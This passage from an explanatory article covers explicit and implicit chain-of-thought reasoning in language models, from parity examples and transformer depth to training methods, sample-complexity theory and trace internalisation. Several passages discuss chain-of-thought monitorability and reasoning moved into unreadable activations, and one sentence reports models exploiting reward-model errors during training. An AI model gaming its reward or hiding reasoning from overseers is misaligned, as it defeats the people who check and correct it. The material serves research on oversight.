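# Explicit and implicit intermediate reasoning in language model training

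## What do "explicit" and "implicit" intermediate reasoning mean?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a question, it can answer immediately or write out its working first. Researchers call the text between the question and the final answer a chain of thought, or a trace. Reasoning is explicit if the intermediate results appear in that text as tokens (the words, word pieces and symbols that a model handles), which the model can use when it generates later tokens. Reasoning is implicit if the network computes the intermediate results in its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and never writes them down. The choice affects training, because a developer can show a model a written step or score one, and oversight, because a person can check only the written steps.

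### One token at a time

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. To produce the next token, the model turns every token so far into a vector, passes the vectors up through the stack, and reads a probability for each possible next token off the top. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, write this as

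$$h_t = F_\theta(E(x_1),\dots,E(x_t)), \qquad p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{Softmax}(W h_t),$$

where $E$ turns tokens into vectors, $F_\theta$ is the stack, $h_t$ is the vector at the top and $W$ maps it to scores for the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the stack again. One such run is a forward pass.

*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that after each pass, only the chosen token goes back in at the bottom of the stack. The vectors from earlier positions stay in memory, and later positions can consult them, but a vector that layer 10 produced is available only to the layers above layer 10. An unwritten result can therefore only move up the stack, and each further operation on it uses up some of a fixed number of layers. A result that the model has written as a token starts again at the bottom, where every layer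 of every later pass can work on it. But writing a result as a token compresses it, because a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the vector it replaces holds a long list of numbers.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the trace as working memory because any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) estimates how long is "long enough" by counting the longest run of elementary operations that a model can perform one after another between two readable tokens. For Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, the upper bound is $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ for a text of $T$ tokens, or 4,490 at the maximum length. Doubling the length of the text adds eight operations. For the 27-billion-parameter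 version, the bound is 11,662. These bounds describe what the architecture allows, and a trained model may use much less. A model can perform longer series of steps by writing, since each written token adds another pass in sequence.

### Parity of four bits

A small example makes the difference concrete. Take four bits, each coded as 1 or −1, and ask for their parity, which in this coding is simply their product: −1 if the number of −1s is odd, and 1 otherwise. For the input −1, 1, −1, −1, the explicit trace is the list of running products:

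- first bit: −1
- times the second bit, 1: −1
- times the third bit, −1: 1
- times the fourth bit, −1: −1

The model writes −1, −1, 1, −1, and the last of these is the answer. The answer-only version is the single token −1. Each step of the trace depends only on the previous product and one new bit, while the answer-only version depends on all four bits at once. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) uses this set-up with up to 50 bits. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) studies a similar problem in which the model must also discover which bits count.

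As Tsilivis and colleagues point out, a shallow transformer can represent parity at any length without writing out intermediate steps. Attention, the mechanism by which one position draws on others, averages the bits, and a small network turns the average into a sign. Neither step computes running products. Models still have great trouble learning long parities from answers alone, but this has little to do with their capacity.

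On other tasks, transformers do run out of depth. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, keep the running-product format but replace 1 and −1 with the elements of other finite groups. For the group of the sixty even permutations of five objects, they show that a transformer limited to a fixed number of passes does no better than guessing once the input is long. Their small transformers, trained to write the running product, solved every length tested from 8 to 128. Accuracy dropped to chance when the researchers erased the trace before the answer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a constant-depth transformer that writes $T$ steps can solve anything that a logic circuit with $T$ gates can solve.

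Written steps might therefore help for two separate reasons. They can make a computation possible, or they can make an already possible computation learnable. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, and parity bears only on learnability.

### Four forms, and a loose word

Other arrangements fall between a complete trace and a bare answer. The table shows four of them for the same input.

| Form | What the model writes | Where the running products are |
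|---|---|---|
| Full trace | −1, −1, 1, −1 | All in the text |
| Trace that skips steps | −1, −1 (after the second and fourth bits) | Two in the text, two at most in the activations |
| Answer alone | −1 | Only the last in the text |
| Latent reasoning | −1, after some extra internal steps | Only the last in the text; the extra vectors may hold the others |

When a trace skips steps, the written steps are explicit reasoning and any skipped steps the model still carries out are implicit. Researchers sometimes produce such traces on purpose by deleting the written steps piece by piece during training. *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026) summarises this method as moving the chain into the forward pass. A model can give an answer alone because it was never trained on written steps, or because its prompt has turned them off, as in the "no-think mode" that some models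 offer alongside a "think mode".

In latent reasoning, the model takes extra computing steps on internal vectors instead of words. In the notation above, an ordinary model feeds $E(x_{t+1})$, the vector of the token it has just chosen, into the next pass. Coconut, the best-known latent reasoning design, feeds in $h_t$ instead, repeats this for a number of steps, and then returns to text for the answer. Its intermediate steps aren't limited to the information a single token can carry, but they also can't be read as text. Researchers have to test whether the intermediate vectors hold anything like running products.

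The literature uses "implicit" for skipped steps, bare answers and latent reasoning alike. The most careful definition comes from a survey by Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Write $x$ for the question, $a$ for the answer and $\pi_\theta$ for the model. In explicit reasoning the model first generates textual steps and then answers from them:

$$y_{1:T} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x), \qquad a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{1:T}).$$

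In implicit reasoning a hidden trace takes the place of the text:

$$h_{1:L} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x), \qquad a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, h_{1:L}),$$

where $h_{1:L}$ is a sequence of $L$ internal states, for example hidden activations or latent tokens. The two lines differ only in whether the intermediate steps come out as text. This is tidy, but it flatters the bare answer a little. Every forward pass has activations, so any answer at all fits the second definition, including a lucky guess or a remembered fact. The definition settles where intermediate steps would be if there were any, and leaves open whether there are any.

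Other papers use these terms even more loosely. Cui and colleagues treat "latent" and "implicit" as synonyms. *Learning to Refine Hidden States for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (2026) also uses "implicit" for the computation an ordinary model does in a single forward pass. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) uses "latent reasoning" as the broader term and treats implicit chain of thought as one type of it. Using "implicit" for all unwritten reasoning and "latent" only for designs that add internal steps is clearer, because a result about a latent design such as Coconut may not hold for an ordinary model that answers immediately.

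The boundary of latent reasoning is blurry too. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers more than once before it emits a token. According to the machine-learning writer Raschka, the open model Nanbeige4.2-3B runs a stack of 22 blocks twice. This gives it 44 block applications with the weights of 22, which is much like having a taller stack. Wang and colleagues' design goes further. It keeps the written token and mixes the top vector from the previous pass into it, so a model that writes an ordinary-looking trace can also reason through a second channel that no one can read.

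These distinctions became news in September 2026, after reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looping in part of its network. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, reports the worry that some of the model's reasoning is no longer in language. Raschka notes that OpenAI had not confirmed the design and that Astra still writes traces. OpenAI's chief scientist put the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, any looping is equivalent to using a moderately deeper network, whereas Coconut-style feedback can run for as many steps as the designer chooses.

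In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a test for what counts as an ordinary written step. The model must have learned during its initial training to produce human-understandable output at that point. Its developers must not have added new kinds of output, such as vectors or invented symbols, or altered the model to treat its tokens as a code for another kind of data. Reinforcement learning does not disqualify a trace, even if it makes the trace illegible. So "explicit" describes where the computation goes, and an explicit trace can be hard for a person to follow.

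### How models learn to write traces

Training usually proceeds in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over a huge body of text. In imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, it learns from examples of the desired behaviour, often questions with worked traces. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely.

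The imitation loss, in the form that *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) gives it, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

which is small when the model gives a high probability to each token of the example response, with $m_t = 1$ for the tokens of the response and 0 for those of the question. Each prediction starts from the correct earlier tokens, whatever the model would have written itself, a practice known as teacher forcing. For the parity example the full trace contributes four terms, one per running product, and the third asks only for 1 given the bits and the correct products −1, −1. Answer-only data, meaning questions paired with answers and no steps between them, contributes a single term.

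For the reinforcement learning stage much recent work uses GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which dates from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate how good a response ought to be. GRPO does without it and compares responses with one another. The model samples a group of $G$ responses to one question, they receive rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and response $i$ gets the advantage

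$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

so that training makes responses above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose the group has 16 responses and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If four are correct, each of those gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58; rare successes count for more. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and, as *Group Contrastive Policy Optimization* (2025) notes, the question teaches the model nothing. Reinforcement learning of this kind needs a model that already succeeds now and then, which is a large part of why imitation usually comes first.

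Reinforcement learning can also start without a prior imitation stage. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model called R1-Zero with GRPO directly after pretraining, using a template with instructions to reason before answering. Its traces grew long and effective, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the company began with imitation on thousands of example traces in a conversational style, then ran reinforcement learning, a second round of imitation and a second round of reinforcement learning.

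### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A process reward scores each intermediate step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback (2022)* is an early comparison of the two kinds of supervision on reasoning.

Outcome and process rewards can score the same parity trace differently. Suppose that for the input −1, 1, −1, −1 the model writes the running products −1, −1, −1, −1. The third product is wrong, since it should be 1, and the fourth does not follow from the third. The two errors cancel, so the final answer is correct. An outcome reward gives this trace full marks, and GRPO then assigns the same advantage to every token, including the wrong third product. A process reward would give the third step a lower score. Tsilivis and colleagues also use a reward between these two, which gives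 the whole response a single score and credits it only if every written product is correct or the response is just the correct answer.

Outcome rewards are easy to compute when a program can check the answer, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that they do not identify which step caused a success or failure. Process rewards do, but a person or program has to judge the steps. A few lines of code can do this for parity, while a proof in ordinary prose usually requires another neural network.

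"Reward learning" can therefore mean either that a model learns from rewards, as in GRPO, or that a separate reward model learns to assign them from examples labelled by people or other models. DeepSeek-AI used both for R1. It scored mathematics and code with fixed rules, and for general helpfulness it trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, each with one response marked as preferred. It did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because, in long training runs, it had seen the models being trained exploit the reward models' errors. Process rewards often carry this risk because, as *VeriGate* (2026) stresses, the process reward model that assigns them is also learned and can be biased or badly calibrated.

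## Why are written-out steps easier to learn by imitation?

Even a shallow transformer can represent parity, so written steps can help only with learning it. Most of the theory uses the harder version, in which the learner (any procedure that turns examples into a predictor) also has to discover which bits matter. The answer is the product of $k$ of the $n$ random input bits, with the same $k$ positions used in every example. Suppose there are five bits and the hidden set is the first, second and fourth. For the input 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, an answer-only example gives the single token 1. The full trace is 1, −1, 1, where the first token is the first bit, the second is the product of the first two bits, and the third is that product times the fourth bit.

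### What a learner can find in each kind of example

Suppose a learner with answer-only data compares the second bit with the answer to see whether it matters. The answer is the second bit times the product of the first and fourth, and that product is as random as a coin flip, so the second bit matches the answer half the time. So does the third bit, which is irrelevant. Even the product of the first and second bits, which is two thirds of the solution, matches the answer only half the time. Write $\chi_S(x)$ for the product of the bits at a set $S$ of positions. For any two different sets,

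$$\mathbb{E}[\chi_S(x)\,\chi_{S'}(x)] = 0,$$

because the shared bits cancel and at least one random bit remains. A guess with all but one of the right bits looks exactly as bad as a guess with none of them.

With traces, the learner does a series of small searches instead. Each written product is the previous product times one input bit. Among the examples whose first product is 1, the second product always equals the second bit, and it matches each other bit only about half the time, or at least less often. The learner can find the right bit by testing $n$ candidates one at a time, and can repeat this for every later step. Each token depends on only a few earlier ones, a property that Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) call sparse dependence in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*.

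The lack of partial credit is especially bad for gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, which adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the average error. For a network $f_\theta$ and squared error, the only part of this direction that depends on the hidden set is proportional to the average of $\chi_S(x)\nabla f_\theta(x)$. Because different parities are uncorrelated, the squared lengths of these averages, summed over all $N$ possible hidden sets, are at most $\mathbb{E}\|\nabla f_\theta(x)\|^2$, so their mean is at most $1/N$ of that. With 32 hidden bits out of 64, $N$ is about $1.8\times10^{18}$. The gradient is therefore nearly the same whichever set is the right one, and tiny errors in computing it hide the difference.

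Kim and Suzuki extended this argument from unlimited data to finite training sets. Their proof assumes worst-case errors in the gradient, so some real training runs might still succeed, but their experiment supports the same conclusion. They trained one-layer transformers on 100,000 inputs of 64 bits, 32 of them hidden. One model applied its layer 31 times before answering, and its loss depended only on the answer. Although it had room for intermediate steps, its error stayed at the level of guessing. A model trained on the correct intermediate products with teacher forcing solved the task.

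### Representation, examples and computation

A network can fail at a task because it cannot represent the function, because the examples do not determine the function, or because training cannot find it in a reasonable time. These causes are easy to confuse, but parity shows that one can occur without the others.

Representation is not the obstacle. Wen and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer with suitable weights computes hidden parities perfectly without a trace.

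The answers alone also contain enough information to identify the hidden set. If the bits are coded 0 and 1, the answer is the sum of the hidden bits modulo 2. Each answer-only example is then a linear equation whose unknowns are whether each bit belongs to the hidden set. Gaussian elimination solves these equations in about $n^3$ operations. For 64 bits, 74 random examples leave the solution ambiguous only about once in a thousand times. With traces, about 20 examples are enough, because each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates at every step. With 32 steps and 63 wrong candidates per step, the expected number of wrong candidates left after 20 examples is $32\times 63/2^{20}\approx 0.002$.

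| For 64 bits, 32 of them hidden | Answer-only data | Full traces |
|---|---|---|
| Can a small transformer represent the function? | Yes | Yes |
| How many examples does a well-chosen method need? | About 74 | About 20 |
| Did gradient training find the function in Kim and Suzuki's experiment? | No | Yes, with teacher forcing |

So traces reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about four, and the rest of their advantage here is computational. Gaussian elimination combines equations from different examples, whereas ordinary training only averages over them. Kim and Suzuki cite earlier work implying that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent can still, in principle, solve parity in polynomial time.

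"Sample complexity", the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy, therefore depends on the learner. Wen and colleagues counted how many fresh examples a standard transformer used before it stopped making errors. With 100 bits and a one-layer model, answer-only training needed more examples than the researchers allowed once four or more bits were hidden. With traces, the model succeeded at every size they tried, from 20 to 100 hidden bits, and the number of examples grew roughly in proportion to the number of hidden bits. They also proved that answer-only training needs exponentially many examples, but only for models that are too small to store enough examples and that go through the data a fixed number of times.

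More passes over the data help answer-only training. On a problem with 20 bits, 6 of them hidden, most of the transformers that saw the same 10,000 answer-only examples 1,000 times reached perfect accuracy. With traces, 5 passes were enough. The small answer-only set therefore contained the necessary information, but training took 200 times as many passes to extract it. Oddly, answer-only training failed on a set of a million examples, although it had worked on a set of 50,000.

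### From parity to any computation

Slightly before these transformer results, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, gave what they describe as the first proof that intermediate steps can make an otherwise unlearnable task learnable for a neural network. Earlier theory had shown only that learning fails without the steps. They analysed a recurrent network, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time, trained on hidden parity with a tree of partial products written after the input. The number of updates it needs is polynomial in the number of bits.

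They then extended the result to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, provided the training data spell out enough simple steps. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are impossible to learn efficiently from inputs and outputs alone. Ciphers illustrate why, because designers build them so that nobody can predict the output from past pairs of inputs and outputs. Yet each internal operation is simple, and anyone who could watch the operations could copy them.

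*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) shows that even a very simple network can be enough when the steps are written out. A linear predictor, which chooses the next token by comparing weighted sums of the input, cannot compute even the parity of two bits in one step. Over many written steps, though, it can approximate any efficiently computable function, because choosing a token is a nonlinear operation and each step can build on the previous choices. Malach also trained a plain feed-forward network, with 775 million parameters and no attention, to multiply four-digit numbers by writing out the whole calculation. It got 96.9% of held-out products exactly right, matching the figure reported for a fine-tuned transformer with 7 billion parameters. The training set drew on three quarters of all possible pairs, so the experiment tested whether the network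 could fill gaps between training examples, not whether it could multiply longer numbers.

In 2024, Kim and Suzuki, and independently Wen and colleagues, extended the parity argument to transformers. In all this work, the difficulty shifts to producing the training data, because someone has to supply the steps. Malach therefore proposed treating the length of the trace as a separate measure of how hard a task is to learn.

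### One generator, applied T times

Malach's guarantee also gets weaker as traces get longer. He allows a different predictor at each position, so a chain of $T$ steps means learning $T$ predictors. But a language model uses the same weights for every token. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework based on this reuse, and much of the later theory adopts it.

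A next-token generator $f$ is a function that maps any string of tokens to one further token. Starting from a prompt $x$, one appends $f(x)$, applies $f$ to the longer string, and repeats until there are $T$ new tokens, the last of which is the answer. The true generator belongs to a known class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all possible settings of a network's weights. The learner receives random prompts, with either all $T$ new tokens for every prompt or only the last token for every prompt. In both cases, it must then predict the final token for new prompts from the same source. The sample complexity $m$ is the smallest number of examples that guarantees an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

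How large $m$ must be depends on how flexible the class is. For yes/no predictions, the standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible combination of labels. For example, suppose each rule in a class labels a number 1 if it is at or above some cut-off and 0 otherwise. A single number can get either label, depending on the cut-off. With two numbers, no cut-off gives 1 to the smaller and 0 to the larger, so the VC dimension is 1. A class with VC dimension 100 can fit any labels on some set of 100 inputs, so a good fit on that set is no evidence that the rule will work elsewhere. In ordinary learning, without chains, the number of examples needed is proportional to $(V+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ for a class of VC dimension $V$.

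For generators with two possible tokens, Joshi and colleagues proved upper bounds that grow like $V\log T$ when the chain is visible and like $VT$ when only the answer is. The gap arises in their proofs from the number of strings on which the generator may have acted, which enters the bounds through a logarithm. With $m$ visible chains, the data contain all $mT$ of these strings, which gives a $\log T$ term. With answers alone, the learner does not know what came between the prompt and the answer and has to allow for as many as $2^T$ continuations of each prompt, or $m2^T$ in total, which gives a term proportional to $T$.

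They also found a computational gap in a very simple class, where the next bit is 1 if a weighted sum of the last $d$ bits reaches a cut-off. Given the chains, linear programming finds suitable weights in polynomial time. Given only the answers, no polynomial-time method can learn to predict them, under a hardness assumption that follows from common cryptographic ones. Yet order $d^2$ answer-only examples contain enough information to learn the task, however long the chain, so the obstacle is computation, as with parity.

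### How the number of examples grows with the chain

Joshi and colleagues left open whether learning from chains needs the $\log T$, and whether answer-only learning can have growth rates between constant and linear. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) answered both questions in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*.

Their first theorem is about visible chains. For every class of binary generators with finite VC dimension, there is a constant $c$ that depends on the class but not on $T$, such that the sample complexity satisfies

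$$m \le \frac{c}{\varepsilon}\left(\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

The guarantee for chains of 10,000 steps is the same as for chains of 10. The proof treats each chain of $T$ steps as $T$ separate next-token examples and shows that a few of the original chains are enough to reconstruct a predictor that fits all of them.

The second theorem is about answers alone. The functions from prompt to final answer form an ordinary class of yes/no rules, $\mathcal{F}^{\mathrm{e2e},T}$, and its VC dimension fixes the number of examples up to constant factors. Take any growth rate $r(T)$ that never decreases and satisfies $r(T_1+T_2)\le r(T_1)+r(T_2)$. Constants, square roots and $T$ itself all qualify. Then there is a class of binary generators with

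$$r(T)\;\le\;\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F}^{\mathrm{e2e},T})\;\le\;2\,r(T)\quad\text{for all } T\ge 1.$$

One class from the proof has VC dimension 1 and still reaches the linear worst case. Each generator in it has a secret, infinite string of bits. If the text so far is the beginning of the secret string, the generator outputs the next secret bit, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the secret string starts with $T$ zeros, and the prompts are strings of 1 to $T$ zeros. After $T$ steps, the answer to a prompt of $i$ zeros is secret bit number $T+i$. These $T$ answers are independent of one another, so a learner who sees only answers must collect them one by one, while the chain for the longest prompt contains all $T$ of them. To get slower growth, Hanneke and colleagues allow ones only at sparse positions in the secret string, which leaves fewer free bits in any stretch of length $T$.

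The second theorem establishes which growth rates can occur, but not which of them applies to arithmetic or legal argument. For classes at the constant end of the range, answer-only learning does not need many more examples as the chain gets longer. Hanneke and colleagues also prove that no dimension of the usual kind can both identify the classes with slower than linear growth and bound that growth.

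Other work tightens the first theorem, whose constant can be exponentially larger than the VC dimension. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) finds the best possible rate and concludes that longer chains carry no inherent penalty when the learner is given correct full traces. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives a similar result for learners that receive examples one at a time, under a stronger condition than finite VC dimension.

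The optimal method is far too slow to run. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, match its rate for two-token alphabets with a much simpler method, which trains several predictors on random resamples of the traces and combines their votes on each token. Ordinary imitation trains one predictor to fit the traces, and in bad cases its rate still depends on $\log T$. This dependence is mild, since going from 100 steps to 10,000 doubles $\log T$, while a term proportional to $T$ would rise a hundredfold.

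### How much a trace adds to the answer

These bounds treat all traces alike, although some are much more informative than others. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, propose a measure of the difference. Compare the true rule $h_\star$ with a rival $h$, where each rule produces a trace and an answer for every prompt, and define

$$I(h_\star,h) = -\log \Pr[\text{same trace and same answer}].$$

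If the two rules agree completely on 99% of prompts, a random example exposes the rival 1% of the time, and $I$ is about 0.01. The CoT information $I(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest such value among all rivals that give the wrong answer on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts. For a finite class $\mathcal{H}$, it is enough to have

$$m=\frac{\log|\mathcal{H}|+\log(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}$$

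examples and to pick any rule that fits their traces and answers. The corresponding formula for answer-only data has $\varepsilon$ in the denominator. Since $I(\varepsilon)$ is never smaller than $\varepsilon$, correct traces from a rule in the class never make the guarantee worse.

Suppose that every rival with more than 1% wrong answers matches the true rule in both trace and answer on at most half of the prompts. Then $I(0.01)$ is at least 0.69, and an example with its trace teaches as much as about 69 examples without traces. Traces unrelated to the answers would add nothing, while one example would be enough if each trace stated the entire rule.

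CoT information shows no benefit from traces for parity. If a candidate set has only the last hidden bit wrong, its trace is correct until the last step, where it is wrong on half of the inputs. Checking the answer alone would reveal the error just as often. The formula therefore requires more than 60 examples in the 64-bit problem, with or without traces, although about 20 traces are enough. It treats every wrong set as if it were as hard to detect as the hardest one, but most wrong sets produce errors at many steps. CoT information is useful for estimating how much faster errors fall as annotated data accumulate, but it does not measure computation, which accounts for most of parity's difficulty.

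### Generators that sample at random

In the results so far, each prompt has exactly one correct chain, but language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) therefore studies generators that output a probability for the next bit. A trace shows one random outcome per step, and the learner has to estimate the probability that the final bit, after $M$ steps, is 1. The error is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the estimated probabilities are from the true ones.

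In general, the number of examples needed to learn from traces can depend on the chain's length, $M$. Small errors in the probabilities add up over the chain, so keeping the final error to $\varepsilon$ may require learning the one-step rule to within $\varepsilon/M$. Doron-Arad and colleagues prove that learning from traces never takes more examples than learning the one-step rule to that precision, and that for some classes it takes about as many. They also show that answer-only learning takes at most about $M/\varepsilon$ times as many examples as learning from traces to a somewhat stricter accuracy. Some classes come close to that limit.

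The comparison is more concrete for one natural class, in which the probability of a 1 is a logistic function of a weighted sum of the last $d$ bits. This is a random version of the cut-off rule above. With chains of $d^2$ steps, and ignoring logarithmic factors, about $d/\varepsilon$ traces are enough, while learning from answers alone takes about $d^2/\varepsilon$ examples. Learning from traces is also possible in polynomial time, whereas learning from answers alone is not if learning parity with noise is hard, as cryptographers commonly assume. In that problem, a random fraction of the answers to a hidden parity are wrong, so Gaussian elimination, which made answer-only parity easy, fails because some of the equations are false.

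### Which assumptions hold for real text?

The guarantees that do not depend on length assume correct traces, a generator that the learner can represent, and test prompts from the same source as the training prompts. Real language data violate all three assumptions to some extent.

People who write worked solutions make mistakes, and some of the mistakes cancel out or have no effect on the answer. This differs from random sampling as Doron-Arad and colleagues model it, where the learner tries to match the generator's own probabilities, including its probabilities of making mistakes. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* leaves noisy and partial traces as open problems. Hanneke and colleagues also point out that their model allows only one correct output per prompt, while a theorem may have many valid proofs.

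A more basic problem with the assumption about the generator is that people write down only part of their thinking. If a step in a proof depends on scratch work that was left out, a function of the preceding text cannot reliably reproduce it. In their paper on CoT information, Altabaa and colleagues describe the extreme case, a class of rules that can match all of the answers but none of the traces. Every rule then gets every trace wrong, so fitting the traces doesn't help the learner choose between rules, and it would do better to discard them and train on the answers. The guarantee that traces never hurt therefore holds only for traces the learner could have produced.

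Most real traces are presumably much better than that. Wen and colleagues looked for sparse dependence in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by measuring how widely a model's attention spreads over earlier tokens. In the open model Qwen2-7B, attention was more concentrated when the text included the solution steps than when the answer followed the question directly, and it was more concentrated still in a version trained further on mathematics. This fits the theory, but the evidence comes from only one pair of models. It is also indirect, because attention patterns show which tokens a model draws on, and these may differ from the tokens the next step logically requires.

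The VC-based comparison has a limitation of its own. A real network stores its weights in a finite number of bits, so its possible settings form a finite class. For finite classes, Joshi and colleagues prove that

$$m\le \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\log|\mathcal{F}|+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

answer-only examples are enough, whatever the length of the chain. With a billion weights of 16 bits each, $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ is about 11 billion, so nobody would plan a training run around this bound. But it does mean that, for a network of fixed size, the number of answer-only examples needed cannot keep growing with $T$ forever. The growth rates alone therefore do not explain why a particular network learns better from traces. The computational results are a better explanation. Gradient training can find a series of easy steps, and it often cannot find the composite function even when the data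 determine it.

Test prompts also differ from training prompts in topic, wording and length, and none of these guarantees covers such changes. Even when the prompts come from the same source, the model's inputs change, because in use it builds on its own steps instead of the correct ones that teacher forcing supplies during training. Wies and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates at the individual steps, each measured when all earlier steps are correct. For 50 steps with an error rate of 0.1% each, that is at most 5%. At 2% each, the bound is 100%, and if errors were independent and the model never recovered from one, about 36% of its chains would be fully correct.

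Kim and Suzuki saw errors accumulate during training as well. When they removed teacher forcing, the model's loss on the steps fell, but its answers never got better than guessing. The model solved the task only after they added a filter that blanked out later steps until the earlier ones became informative.

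## Can a model be trained to carry out the steps without writing them?

Kim and Suzuki's transformer had the capacity to carry out the intermediate steps of parity but never learned to do so from answers alone. One remedy is to show the model the steps during training and leave them out afterwards. Learning would then be about as easy as with written traces, and the trained model would still answer immediately. Researchers have tried this since 2023, mostly on multiplication and school mathematics, and it works very well on some problems.

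### Copying a teacher's hidden states

Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, first fine-tuned a teacher model to write traces. The teacher produces a vector at every layer for each token it writes. With $L$ layers and $T$ trace tokens, this gives a grid of $L\times T$ vectors, far more than another model could predict in one pass. They kept only $L$ of them, roughly along the grid's diagonal, starting with the layer-1 vector at the start of the trace, then the layer-2 vector a little further on, and so on up to the top layer. They then trained in three steps.

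1. A student model learns to produce the answer from the question and the teacher's diagonal vectors, which replace some of its own hidden states.
2. An emulator with the same number of layers learns to predict those vectors from the question alone, one per layer.
3. The researchers connect the emulator to the student and train the pair on final answers.

The last step uses no traces, so the combined system may drift away from the teacher's method.

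The emulator is harder to train on questions with several correct traces. If someone owns 30 history books and 25 literature books, the trace can begin with either number. An emulator that minimises squared error would predict the average of the two possible vectors, which matches neither trace. Deng and colleagues therefore designed the emulator to select from several candidate vectors, and during training they used the actual trace token to determine which candidate it should fit.

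The tests used GPT-2, an open model from 2019, with about 808,000 multiplication problems for training. The medium-sized version got 2% of five-digit by five-digit products right after answer-only training and 96% after distillation. The smallest version got only 10% right after distillation. On GSM8K, the medium-sized version reached 22% with distillation, compared with 17% for answer-only training and 44% with written traces.

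### Deleting the trace token by token

A simpler method, which Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) called stepwise internalisation, needs no teacher. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, they trained a model on full traces and then deleted tokens from the beginning of the trace as training continued. For $12\times34$, with the digits of each number reversed so that the ones come first, the trace is 84 + 063, which stands for 48 + 360. The training example changes as follows.

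| Stage | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | (none) | 8 0 4 |

After $t$ training steps the schedule has deleted

$$s(t)=\left\lfloor \Delta\,\frac{t}{N}\right\rfloor$$

tokens, where $N$ is the number of steps in one pass through the data and $\Delta$ is the number of tokens to delete per pass. With $\Delta=8$, a nine-digit multiplication, whose trace has 246 tokens, takes about 31 passes to lose its trace entirely.

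Each deletion changes the task abruptly, which can make training collapse. Deng and colleagues took two precautions. They reset the optimiser at every deletion because its running gradient statistics no longer applied. They also deleted one or more extra tokens about 2% of the time so that the model could practise the next stage before reaching it. Even so, accuracy on seven-digit multiplication briefly fell to zero, then recovered. Without either precaution, it did not fully recover. Training also failed when they deleted 16 tokens per pass. On nine-digit multiplication, two runs differed only in their random seed, but one succeeded and the other failed.

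Deleting tokens from the end of the trace worked much worse than deleting them from the beginning. Deng and colleagues suspect this is because the model can spread the work of the early tokens over all the positions of the question. The late tokens depend on the early ones, so the model would have to fit the work of the late ones into the few positions just before the answer.

When training did succeed, the results on multiplication were striking. These are the figures for the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers.

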